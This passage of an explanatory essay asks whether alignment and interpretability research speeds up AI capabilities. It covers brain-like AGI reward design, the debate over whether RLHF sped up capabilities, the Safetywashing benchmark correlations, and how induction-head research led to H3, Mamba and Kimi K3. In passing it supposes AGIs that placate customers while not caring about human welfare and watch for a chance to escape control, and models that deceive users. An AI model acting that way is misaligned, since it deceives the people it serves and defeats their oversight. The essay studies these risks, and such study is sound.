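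George could answer that nobody would buy a robot that breaks vases, so developers will have to fix its motives before selling it. That seems right for faults customers can see. Byrnes replies that companies could make money for a while from AGIs that didn't care about human welfare, just as slaveholders profited from people who hated them and were watching for a chance to revolt. An AGI that understood its customers would know how to keep them satisfied for as long as it needed to.

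Byrnes and George also disagree about what slow progress would give people time to do. Byrnes agrees that AGI may be a long way off, but says the important period runs from when the new algorithms cause problems everyone can see to when they can escape human control. Few people will pay attention to the algorithms until they outperform language models, and most of the discoveries could come before then. Byrnes thinks the important period might last a couple of years or not exist at all. Such a short period is plausible if the cortex uses one algorithm that works badly until the last pieces are in place. If it uses many separate tricks, each of which makes AI a bit better, people are more likely to get the gradual warning that George expects.

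### What the neuroscience funders are paying for

In February 2026 George left Google DeepMind for Astera, a research institute. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) commits over a billion dollars to the AGI work over the coming decade. Astera (2025) had already promised more than $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao, known for her work on how the brain recognises faces. The two programmes are meant to inform each other. Byrnes also works at Astera, as a research fellow.

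Jed McCaleb, Astera's co-founder, presents the work as good for safety. He says nobody knows how to keep the goals of current AI systems aligned as circumstances change, or how to explain their decisions reliably. He says systems based on the brain could be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". But a system could think and perceive as humans do and still want something quite different. Byrnes attributes human thinking and perception mostly to the learning subsystem, so in his view copying that subsystem wouldn't make an AI want what people want.

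The research questions in Astera's *Neuro-AI* have the same emphasis. They include how an agent learns continuously from experience, how higher-level planning arises, and what the structure of the cortex reveals about learning from little data. One question is about how an agent works out which of its actions earned a reward, but that is a question about learning, and none are about what the rewards should be. In Byrnes's terms, this is largely research on the part that is close to a recipe. McCaleb also wants to do it in line with Astera's commitment to open science, because he thinks distributed work across the field serves progress on AGI better than keeping insights private.

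Other people expect neuroscience to help alignment more directly. An essay in The Transmitter argues that researchers could study how the brain interprets ambiguous instructions, models other minds and follows social norms, and use this to build AI systems that better match human intentions. Researchers are also already applying to artificial networks some of the methods neuroscientists have developed over decades of studying biological ones. The first proposal crosses Byrnes's boundary, because an AI system that models other minds well can use that ability to work out what its user meant or how to deceive them, depending on its motives.

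### Partial progress towards copying a brain

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom raised a related worry about *whole brain emulation*, which means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Some people see this as a safer route to machine intelligence, because the copy should keep the original person's motives and its makers could copy the parts without knowing how they produce thought. Bostrom pointed out that people pursuing emulation might get brain-inspired AI first, because engineers who had learned a few of the brain's principles along the way could combine them with existing methods long before anyone could copy a whole brain.

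Byrnes's division suggests why such a project could be more dangerous half-finished than finished. A complete copy includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, and so presumably the person's drives. If researchers understood the cortex first, they could build something with human abilities and give it any reward function. They might well understand the cortex first if it uses one general algorithm, because the steering subsystem seems to be a collection of special-purpose circuits that they would have to work out one at a time.

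This doesn't mean people should stop mapping brains. Byrnes thinks some approaches to alignment might need a map of the connections in a human brain, which seems decades away to him. But the same map could also help other people study the cortex.

### Whether the parts can be separated

Scientists can study some reward circuits without knowing how the cortex learns, as those who found the cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus did. It is harder to design a reward function for a powerful learner without knowing how that learner works. *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the opening post of Byrnes's series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised in 2026), gives the example of Enrico Fermi, who invented control rods before he started the first nuclear chain reaction. Fermi got the order right, but control rods work by absorbing the neutrons that keep the reaction going, so he had to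 understand the reaction fairly well before he could design them.

Similarly, the robot's programmers can easily write "deduct 20 points", but the robot also has to recognise when something has broken. If it learned its model of the world from scratch, nobody chose which numbers in the model would stand for a broken vase. The reward for a state of the world *s* is therefore *R*(φ(*s*)), where φ(*s*) is the robot's learned description of that state. The programmers choose *R*, but the robot learns φ and may change it with further learning, so fixing *R* doesn't fix the robot's goals. Evolution had a similar difficulty with friendship, because genes can't specify in advance which cells in the cortex will come to represent a particular friend.

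Researchers might use interpretability to find the right numbers. Byrnes supports that work but warns against relying on it. Some of what a brain-like AGI knows might be very hard to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming. There could be millions of entries to examine, and they would keep changing. If the developers paused the system to check the entries after every change, a less careful competitor would overtake them.

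So people who want to design motives need to know something about the learner. Byrnes thinks they already know enough to make progress. He wants them to work out how to give an AGI good motives before anyone discovers the exact data structures and updating rules that let it build a powerful model of the world. This seems workable as long as a rough outline of the learner is enough. But if a safe reward function depends on exactly how the system stores what it has learned, people will have to discover those dangerous details before they can finish designing the motives.

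Research on drives can also raise capabilities. Byrnes says that an AGI with no motivation would hardly learn anything, since people get good at mathematics partly by wanting to think about it all the time. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the brain probably has many specific cost functions (built-in measures of error) that train different parts of the cortex to learn exactly what an animal needs. Engineers who discovered these functions might build AI systems that learn much faster. The distinction that matters for alignment may therefore be between different parts of the steering subsystem. A circuit for curiosity would make almost any system more capable, while a circuit for compassion would mainly change how the system used its abilities. Byrnes makes roughly this distinction when he says that motivation is part of intelligence but concern for others isn't.

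All this matters less if AGI comes from language models. Byrnes attributes their abilities overwhelmingly to imitation. A model that learns to predict human writing learns both chemistry and how a considerate person answers a question, so at that stage it has no separate part for motives. He thinks this helps explain why such models often follow instructions sensibly. But he doesn't expect imitation to produce systems that can make discoveries far beyond what humans already know, or to work for brain-like AGI. If Pachocki's forecast for systems on the current path is right, most of the danger could come before anyone has worked out how the cortex learns.

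People could also add a steering subsystem to a language model. *Steering subsystems*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that people may find this irresistible, because it could make the models much more capable very quickly. The post also argues that aligning the steering subsystem is somewhat simpler than aligning the whole system. That would help only if the subsystem controlled what the whole system did. A language model has already learned many habits from human text, and some of them might keep influencing its behaviour whatever goals the subsystem was given.

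## The case that the effects cannot be netted out

People who choose research by its subject, or by how far it is from a recipe, still have to judge whether it will help alignment more than it speeds up capabilities. Ngo has come to doubt that anyone can make this judgement reliably. In 2024 he tried to define alignment research more carefully, but by 2026, in *What just happened?*, he had given up on "alignment research" as a cause to rally people around, because researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had spent years using it to justify work that made AI more capable.

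He doesn't claim to know that this was bad for the world. Working that out would take large-scale reasoning about consequences, which he thinks he can't do reliably. He objects to people relying on such reasoning because it lets them justify almost anything they already wanted to do. Estimating a project's effect means comparing what happens with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Someone who wants to do the project for money, prestige or the feeling of doing something important can pick whichever comparison makes it look good. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, says such motives warped his own reasoning.

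### How the sum can come out either way

If a rival would soon have made the same finding, both the harm and the benefit of publishing it first are smaller. Suppose a finding brings alignment forward by six months and AGI forward by a year, so slack falls by six months. If a rival would have found it three months later, a researcher who wants to publish might count only three months of harm but still count all six months of benefit, and conclude that slack rises by three months. But the rival's publication would have helped alignment researchers too, so the benefit should also shrink to at most three months, which leaves no net gain.

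The researcher could also appeal to an *overhang*, which is unused potential that might later cause a sudden jump in capabilities. If companies have enough computers for a much stronger system and lack only one idea, capabilities will jump when someone finds it. The jump will be bigger if the idea is found later, because companies will have more computers by then. On this argument, finding the idea now makes progress more gradual and gives people more time to react, so the speedup that made the finding look harmful is a reason to think it helpful.

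Ngo accepts that this could happen in principle. But he says that people in the field used the argument to defend faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of AI, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. Their best candidate was the supply of hardware. According to a figure he cites, however, AI investment made up 39% of the growth in America's real GDP in the first nine months of 2025, so large sums were going into hardware too. Some people who made the argument now also take seriously the idea that AI systems could soon improve themselves through software alone. If they can, using up the hardware overhang early wouldn't have prevented a sudden jump.

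### The dispute over human feedback

Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that helped make ChatGPT useful. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Further training then pushes the model towards answers the second network scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI began this work in 2017 as a first step towards better ways of overseeing AI systems. DeepMind and Anthropic later used the technique to build chatbots, also in the name of alignment. Ngo says that researchers mostly never took the next step, and that the work differs very little from what a far-sighted person trying to maximise capabilities would have done.

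He gives a smaller example from his own time at OpenAI. WebGPT could browse the internet, and he remembers a colleague presenting it as alignment research on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which a researcher on the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

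*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends Christiano's work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. When he started, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in the deeper problems with doing so. He thought researchers needed a basic solution before they could study how it failed. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, need many of the same components as RLHF. He doesn't count every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment, and says researchers should have to show that their work addresses an important failure.

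As for the harm, Christiano argues that RLHF wasn't very important commercially at the time. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations, and that someone would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered. He also makes the overhang argument that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then react more abruptly.

Ngo doubts that imitation would have done as well as RLHF. He cites OpenAI's report that people preferred answers from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a model more than 100 times larger, which he believes OpenAI had trained by imitation. But the judges were the same people whose preferences had trained the smaller model, which may have biased the results in its favor. He also mentions Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was not trained with RLHF and behaved erratically, though others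 blamed careless training by imitation. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has said that you needed RLHF "to build a real chatbot". This evidence suggests that RLHF mattered commercially, but doesn't show how much.

Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, tried to estimate how much RLHF had sped up AI capabilities. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, or 2% to 5% of the $200 billion to $500 billion he thought was invested in AI that year. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to 16, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would mean RLHF had brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano later guessed that all his work on RLHF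 and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

The two estimates differ by about ten times, though they aren't fully comparable because Christiano's covers only his own contribution. Few cases in this debate are better documented, and both men knew the people involved. Nobody in the exchange estimated how many weeks RLHF had saved alignment researchers, so they couldn't have calculated the change in slack even if they had agreed about the harm. The estimates are still of some use. If even the critic's guess is a few months, someone who thinks RLHF saved alignment researchers a year can reasonably approve of it without knowing the exact harm.

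RLHF is engineering that requires little understanding of the network, so the dispute is mainly a test of how well researchers judge the effects of their own work.

### Small effects that add up

The claim that someone else would have done the work anyway is harder to assess than it looks. Habryka recalls that supporters of the work told him it might well not happen otherwise. Ngo adds that the "someone else" was usually another researcher with alignment motives making the same excuse.

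Suppose that three labs could each develop a technique, and that any of them would start a race by doing so. If the other two are going ahead, a lab that holds back doesn't delay the race at all. But if all three held back, the race might start three years later. Adding up the labs' separate effects would give zero and miss this joint effect.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply to Christiano's arguments, similarly warns that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher reasoned this way. It also argues that a slight push early in a period of exponential growth could bring catastrophe much closer, but that doesn't follow from exponential growth alone. If capabilities double every year, a single gain of 5% brings every later milestone forward by the same 26 days. The effect is larger only if the push also speeds up growth, as ChatGPT may have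 done by attracting investment.

Ngo compares researchers who speed up capabilities a little now, expecting a net benefit for alignment, to investors who think the market is in a bubble but plan to sell before it bursts. The investors' success depends on what everyone else does, and in the meantime they make the bubble bigger. Ngo thinks people should choose as though they were also deciding for many others, because others may copy them or reason the same way. Under this rule, each lab in the three-lab example would count the full three years.

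People applying the rule still have to judge who the others are. If a fourth lab would go ahead regardless, the first three gain nothing by holding back. Ngo recommends applying the rule too often rather than too seldom, even if that means missing some good opportunities. He also wants people to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it when events disprove those beliefs.

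Ngo's *What just happened?* recommends research that aims at deep scientific understanding and is done by people of high integrity. This standard is harder to use as an excuse than a forecast about AGI, because colleagues can judge whether the work explains anything. But Ngo calls such research "robustly valuable", which is a claim about its effects. A full explanation of superposition would be deep science, but it might also make models much cheaper to train. Someone who wanted to publish it could still use Ngo's standard as an excuse.

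Holding back is also hard to reward. A researcher at ACS, an alignment group in Prague, commented on Ngo's essay that in early 2023 its members had discussed several fairly obvious ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down their intermediate thoughts. They chose not to publish these and kept working on theory. The group got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping people and raising money. Another commenter replied that this was far better than being paid to bring about a disaster sooner. That may be enough for people who are already convinced, but if the field depends on researchers holding back, it also has to keep those researchers.

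### Effects too indirect to track

Nanda draws a milder conclusion from the same uncertainty. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* gave as an example of possible spillover his work on "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule behind them. Someone might use an explanation of grokking to make networks learn general rules sooner. Nanda replied that any such effect would probably be indirect and extremely hard to model, and that the benefits for alignment, though modest, strongly outweighed the concern. He is also wary of demands for a detailed account of the benefits. He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that safety researchers love to ask how a project will concretely lead to good outcomes, but that it is hard to predict the future.

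Worrying about distant effects can also lead newcomers to put off useful work while they try to answer a question that experienced researchers can't. One participant in the debate guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about spillover into capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, which is at most about five weeks over ten years.

A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argued that once people have decided not to work on capabilities directly, the spillovers from their research probably don't matter. Another commenter replied that the writer Gwern Branwen didn't seem to be trying to advance capabilities, yet researchers cited him as an influence. The first doubted that he accounted for even 0.1% of the variation in progress. The second answered that almost no individual does, but that a field's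 shared rules about publishing might change the speed of capabilities research by about 10%. Both could be right, because a student can reasonably ignore the spillover from a first project even if the field can't ignore the spillover from thousands of them.

### Whether alignment is the right goal

Nielsen thinks that weighing alignment benefits against faster capabilities, as people usually do, leaves out the main danger, which is the power superintelligence gives to whoever uses it. He thinks this power could be catastrophic even if people learn to align superintelligence in time. If there is a cheap and easy way to kill most of humanity, for example, superintelligent systems could help people find it.

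Aligned systems might refuse to help with this, but other people could build or modify systems that wouldn't. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Similarly, RLHF made chatbots polite enough to attract customers and investors, but armies and criminals can use variants of the same techniques for their own purposes. Nielsen compares working on alignment to a swimmer strengthening weak arms, which is worth doing but will eventually make the swimmer worse if they think of nothing else.

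Accounting for this requires another date, when society will have the laws and defences it needs to live with such systems. Suppose that date is 18 years away and AGI is 15 years away. A finding that speeds alignment by four years and AGI by one adds three years of slack for alignment, but society would then be ready four years after AGI instead of three. The finding could still be worthwhile if aligned systems would help people build defences faster. So Nielsen's argument makes the effects harder to add up, but doesn't show that doing so is a mistake. He guesses at the total himself, and fears that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely.

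Part of his case is that unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than aligned ones. Understanding reality is a simple goal, he says, whereas people disagree about what an aligned system should refuse to do. But making sure that a system seeks the truth, and doesn't merely produce answers that look true to its judges, is itself an alignment problem. His argument is stronger once people know how to direct powerful systems, because they will then use those systems for different ends.

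Nielsen suggests that researchers replace the usual question with whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially for governance and defence. This gives fairly clear guidance to someone choosing an employer, but less to someone deciding whether to publish a theory of how networks learn, since universities, regulators and AI companies could all use the theory.

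### Measuring spillover

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, shares Ngo's distrust of researchers who ask others to trust their private calculations, but he thinks they can measure the effects instead. He says experiments can separate safety from capabilities, but thinking about concepts can't. He recommends recording a model's general performance and safety performance before and after applying a technique. For instance, if a method makes it easier to find hidden triggers planted in a network and leaves general accuracy unchanged, it has improved safety without measurably improving capabilities.

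Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, with Hendrycks among them, asked a related question about the safety tests themselves. They wanted to know whether models do better on these tests simply because they are more capable. They went about it as follows:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and put each test on the same scale.
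2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This one combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores, and a model's result on it became its capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by their score on a safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

For *n* models with no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100%.

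Two of the tests that Ren and colleagues examined measure alignment in the sense of giving people answers they like. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. On MT-Bench, language models grade answers to 80 questions, using criteria meant to match human preferences. The table compares the results with some ordinary correlations that the researchers give for context.

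| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and ACT | 81.5% |
| MT-Bench and capabilities score | 78.7% |
| Two tests of general ability, on average | 67.5% |
| Chatbot Arena and capabilities score | 62.1% |

The researchers call any correlation under 40% low, so by their standard both alignment tests largely measure capabilities. The tests' correlations with training compute were almost the same as their correlations with capabilities, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". The researchers also found it hard to predict which safety tests would have low correlations with capabilities. This supports Ngo's doubts about estimates based on argument alone, though it also suggests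 that measurements could replace some of those estimates.

The method doesn't measure whether safety research speeds up capabilities. It compares different models, so a high correlation shows that more capable models tend to score better on the test, not that working on the test's subject will make models more capable. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that the test is any good. Hendrycks's comparison of a model before and after a technique is applied comes closer to measuring spillover, but it captures only the technique's effect on that model. If RLHF had left a model's accuracy unchanged, the comparison would have recorded no spillover, even if the resulting product had attracted billions of dollars for larger models.

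Explanatory research is even harder to measure this way, because it often produces no technique to apply. Comparing accuracy scores from before and after Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads would have shown no gain in capabilities, because the gain came later, in Fu and colleagues' network. Other findings may take years to have such an effect.

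## What understanding has done for capabilities so far

The work on induction heads is the best-documented case of interpretability leading to a new design for AI systems. Four years later, we can trace that design through its successors to a model near the frontier and ask how much of that model's performance is due to interpretability.

### From induction heads to H3

An induction head completes repeated patterns by using information, stored at each token, about the token before it. Given "k 7 b 3 k", it makes "7" more likely to come next. Olsson and colleagues suspected that looser versions of this mechanism, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to predict later parts of a text better than earlier ones. They had strong evidence for small attention-only models, in which switching off the heads greatly reduced in-context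 learning. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

Attention is the part of a transformer that compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. A *state space model* needs less computation for long texts because it keeps a memory of fixed size, which it updates at each token by the rule *x*ᵢ = *Ax*ᵢ₋₁ + *Bu*ᵢ. Here *u*ᵢ is the new input, *A* determines what the memory keeps and *B* determines what it adds. In 2022 such models were still clearly worse than transformers at language.

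To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two toy tasks based on Olsson and colleagues' work. In the first, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of random tokens and again at the end, and the network has to output whatever followed the marker the first time. In the second, called associative recall, the network has to remember several pairs at once. Given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", it should output 2, because 2 was paired with a. The table shows how often small two-layer networks were right.

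| Network | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing state space models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed the H3 layer to supply both. It computes three signals from each token, *Q*, *K* and *V*, as attention does, and combines them like this:

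output = *Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the part of the layer that handles "a" in the example, *K* is 1 at "a" and 0 elsewhere. The shift model delays this signal by one step, so it is 1 at the next token, which is the 2. Multiplying by *V* keeps the 2 and turns the other numbers into 0. The diagonal model stores the 2, and *Q* passes it to the output when "a" appears again. The delay serves the same purpose as the trace in an induction head.

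H3 also did better on real text. Researchers usually measure performance on text by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average error −ln(*P*), where *P* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 125 million parameters and 12 layers on the same text, including hybrids that kept attention in two of the layers.

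| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 was three points better than the best earlier state space model. When each was combined with attention, both hybrids beat the transformer, but H3's advantage over the older design shrank to 0.2 points. So most of the H3 hybrid's one-point lead over the transformer came from combining attention with a state space model, which didn't require the work on induction heads.

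The gains in speed had other sources too. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated 1,240 tokens a second from a prompt of 1,536 tokens, while a similar transformer generated 520. The hybrid was faster because most of its layers had a fixed-size memory, like those of earlier state space models. Fu and colleagues also sped up training through ordinary engineering, with an algorithm that used graphics chips more efficiently.

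### Hyena and harder tests

A few months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3. Hyena alternates multiplication with long convolutions (weighted sums over the earlier tokens), and a small network generates the weights. Poli and colleagues relied on toy tasks from interpretability even more than Fu and colleagues had. They made the tasks harder and used them to choose between ways of generating the weights. On recall over sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%.

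On ordinary text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.2, against 9.1 for a transformer of the same size, with about 18% fewer operations in training. The researchers round this saving to 20%. For their smallest models it was under 1%. A Hyena layer ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but it only became faster somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The 20% figure is for texts of 2,000 tokens, where Hyena needed fewer operations but its layers took longer to run than attention.

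A 20% saving lets a company do 1.25 times as much with the same computers. If computing power grows as fast as in Gan's model, that equals about two months of growth. This assumes that the saving would have held for the largest models and that companies would have adopted the design.

The toy tasks also turned out to be too easy. H3 and Hyena had done almost perfectly on the toy version of recall, but in *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and found that these and similar designs still trailed attention. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that a model could predict by recalling something earlier in the text, though these made up 6.4% of all tokens. On such tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model 20 times its size.

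The toy version had a small vocabulary and only one question, at the end. Ordinary text requires recall at many points. In "Hakuna Matata means no worries. Hakuna Matata means no", a model can use the first sentence to predict "Matata" after "Hakuna" and later "worries" after "no". Arora and colleagues therefore designed a test with several questions at varying distances from the earlier text that answers them. They also found that a model could beat the transformer when they added an operation that adapts to the input, such as sparse attention, to fewer than 10% of its layers.

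So designers had learned of an important ability from interpretability, but their tests of it greatly understated how hard it was. Arora and colleagues discovered this by sorting the models' errors on real text, which didn't require looking inside the models.

### From Mamba to Kimi K3

A 2023 forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, described H3 and Hyena as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Its author thought the two papers would probably not bring AGI much closer, and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art.

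The best-known successor, Gu and Dao's *Mamba* (2023), appeared at the end of that year. Gu and Dao again reasoned from toy tasks, the induction head task and selective copying. In selective copying, a network has to reproduce some tokens and ignore others scattered irregularly among them. Earlier state space models can't do this well because they apply the same *A* and *B* to every token, so a token's content can't affect whether it stays in memory. Mamba computes *B* and some other settings from the token itself. Its basic block also simplifies H3's, which Dao had helped design. Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size, and that Mamba generated text five times as fast.

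Researchers now commonly test new designs on such tasks. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) compares candidates on recall and copying tasks, and *Geometric SSM* (2025) uses the induction head task and a harder version with a longer trigger. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that one Mamba layer and one attention layer together can solve selective copying.

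The Chinese company Moonshot AI brought this line of work close to the frontier. In *Kimi Linear*, a technical report from October 2025, its researchers claimed that their hybrid was the first to beat full attention in fair comparisons across various settings. Most of its layers use *Kimi Delta Attention*, which extends a design called Gated DeltaNet, itself presented as an improvement on Mamba's successor. The layer stores associations in a matrix *W*. When it meets a key κ with a value *v*, it first works out what value the memory would have predicted, then corrects the memory by the error. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update, which in slightly simpler notation is:

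*W*_new = *WD* + β(*v* − *WD*κ) ⊗ κ

Here *D* makes different parts of the memory fade at different rates, and β sets the size of the correction. The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, which stores the correction under the key κ. Suppose nothing fades, β is 1, κ has length 1, and the memory holds the value 2 for "a". If the text now contains "a 5", the error is 3, so the memory adds 3 and then returns 5 for "a". A memory that added each new value to the old one would return 7.

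In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model based on the same kind of layer. It keeps full attention in every fourth layer and in the last one, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined measure of ability, close behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Companies have released stronger models since.

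The 2023 guess has therefore held for designs that use no attention. It looks weaker for hybrids, since K3, a hybrid, trailed the leading models by only a few points. Several of the companies with leading models keep their architectures secret, so some of those models may be hybrids too.

K3's scores are also imperfect evidence about its architecture. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, K3 was far behind the leading models in an independent British test of cyber skills, and also behind in mathematics. This could mean that Moonshot trained K3 partly on the outputs of stronger models, in which case some of its ability came from them.

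### How much of the credit belongs to interpretability

Moonshot claims that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. It attributes this to four changes: Kimi Delta Attention; a new way of connecting layers; a sparser arrangement of the model's specialised parts; and better data and training methods. If the four contributed equally, each would have multiplied efficiency by about 1.26, which is again equivalent to about two months of growth in computing power. Interpretability could account for only part of one of these four gains.

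That part is hard to measure because the design draws on so much other work. Fu and colleagues loosely based the form of H3 on linear attention, an existing, cheaper approximation to attention. The rule of correcting a memory by its error dates from 1960. Researchers also studied associative recall long before induction heads, in simple memory networks in 1969 and as a test for neural networks in the 2010s. Fu and colleagues took their version from a 2016 paper. LeMagIT's *Kimi K3* traces Kimi Delta Attention to Mamba-type models, but notes that, unlike Mamba, it keeps the transformer's queries, keys and values.

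Interpretability gave designers a reason to think that these simple tasks mattered for language. Attention differs from its rivals in many abilities, and a designer has to decide which to imitate. Olsson and colleagues had argued that one of these abilities might explain most in-context learning, and designers then concentrated on it. According to the 2023 case study, the Hyena researchers wrote that their work "would not have been possible without" research on the mechanisms of transformers, including that of Olsson and colleagues.

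The researchers know how they got their ideas, but people tend to be generous in acknowledgements. Arora and colleagues found the same weakness by sorting errors on real text. Somebody would probably have tried that soon even if nobody had discovered induction heads, since many people wanted an alternative to attention that used less compute. A reasonable guess is that interpretability brought this line of work forward by months rather than years.

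One commenter on the case study said researchers had also credited earlier advances to interpretability, but as far as the commenter knew, none had led to real capability gains, especially not ones that lasted as models grew. K3 is now a partial exception, because a distant descendant of H3 works at a very large scale.

### Attention sinks

Another finding about attention led to practical changes more directly. Companies would like chatbots to handle very long conversations cheaply by keeping only the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) explains why models that did this broke down as soon as they dropped the first few tokens, even when those tokens carried no important meaning.

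An attention head gives each token *j* a score *s*ⱼ and a share of its attention equal to *e*^*s*ⱼ / Σ*e*^*s*ₖ. The shares always add up to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even if nothing in the text is relevant. Trained models tend to put this spare attention on the first tokens, called *attention sinks*. When a program deletes the sinks, their attention goes to other tokens and disrupts the calculation. Keeping the first four tokens along with the recent ones solves the problem. Models then ran stably on texts of up to four million tokens, up to 22 times faster than with a method that repeatedly reprocessed the recent text. They still couldn't use information from the deleted tokens in between.

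This meets the standard for understanding used here, because the explanation correctly predicted what would fix the fault. The explanation also suggested a change to attention itself. Adding a term *e*^*b* to the bottom of the fraction means the shares no longer have to add up to 1. Suppose a head gives three irrelevant tokens a score of −2 each. Ordinarily each gets a third of the head's attention. With the added term and *b* set to 0, the three together get about 29% and the rest goes to no token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, include a learned term of this kind. OpenAI's description of the models compared the term to attention sinks and mentioned a similar proposal that a programmer had published shortly before Xiao and colleagues' paper. OpenAI didn't report how much difference the term made.

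Researchers at Alibaba found another useful change to attention before they had an explanation for it. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compared about 30 ways of adding *gates*, which let a network turn down parts of its attention output, and reported that one of them consistently improved performance. The researchers then found that it also reduced attention sinks. K3's full-attention layers also have gates. So understanding attention sinks has helped people explain and choose designs, but at least one useful change to attention came largely from trying many options.

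None of this was alignment research, so understanding can help capabilities without coming from that field. Alignment researchers would not have prevented these gains by publishing more slowly.

### Transferring settings from small models to large ones

The clearest link from theory to practice is in the settings developers must choose before training. One is the *learning rate*, which determines how much each training step changes a network's numbers. Developers can find a good learning rate by testing many values on a small model, but the best value usually changes as the model grows, and testing many values on a very large model costs too much.

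Greg Yang and colleagues solved much of this problem mathematically, by studying how a network behaves as its layers become infinitely wide. A neuron in an inner layer adds up signals from *n* neurons in the layer before. With the usual training method, each step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the sum changes by about *n*η. To keep that change the same in a wider network, developers have to make η proportional to 1/*n*. If a rate of 0.008 works best for layers of 256 neurons, layers of 4,096, which are 16 times as wide, need 0.0005. The theory gives other rules for the first and last layers and for the random numbers a network starts with.

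In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues tested these rules. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the resulting settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results for GPT-3 at that size. Tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model once. The causal link is much stronger than for H3, since the researchers derived the rules from a theory and then showed that the rules worked.

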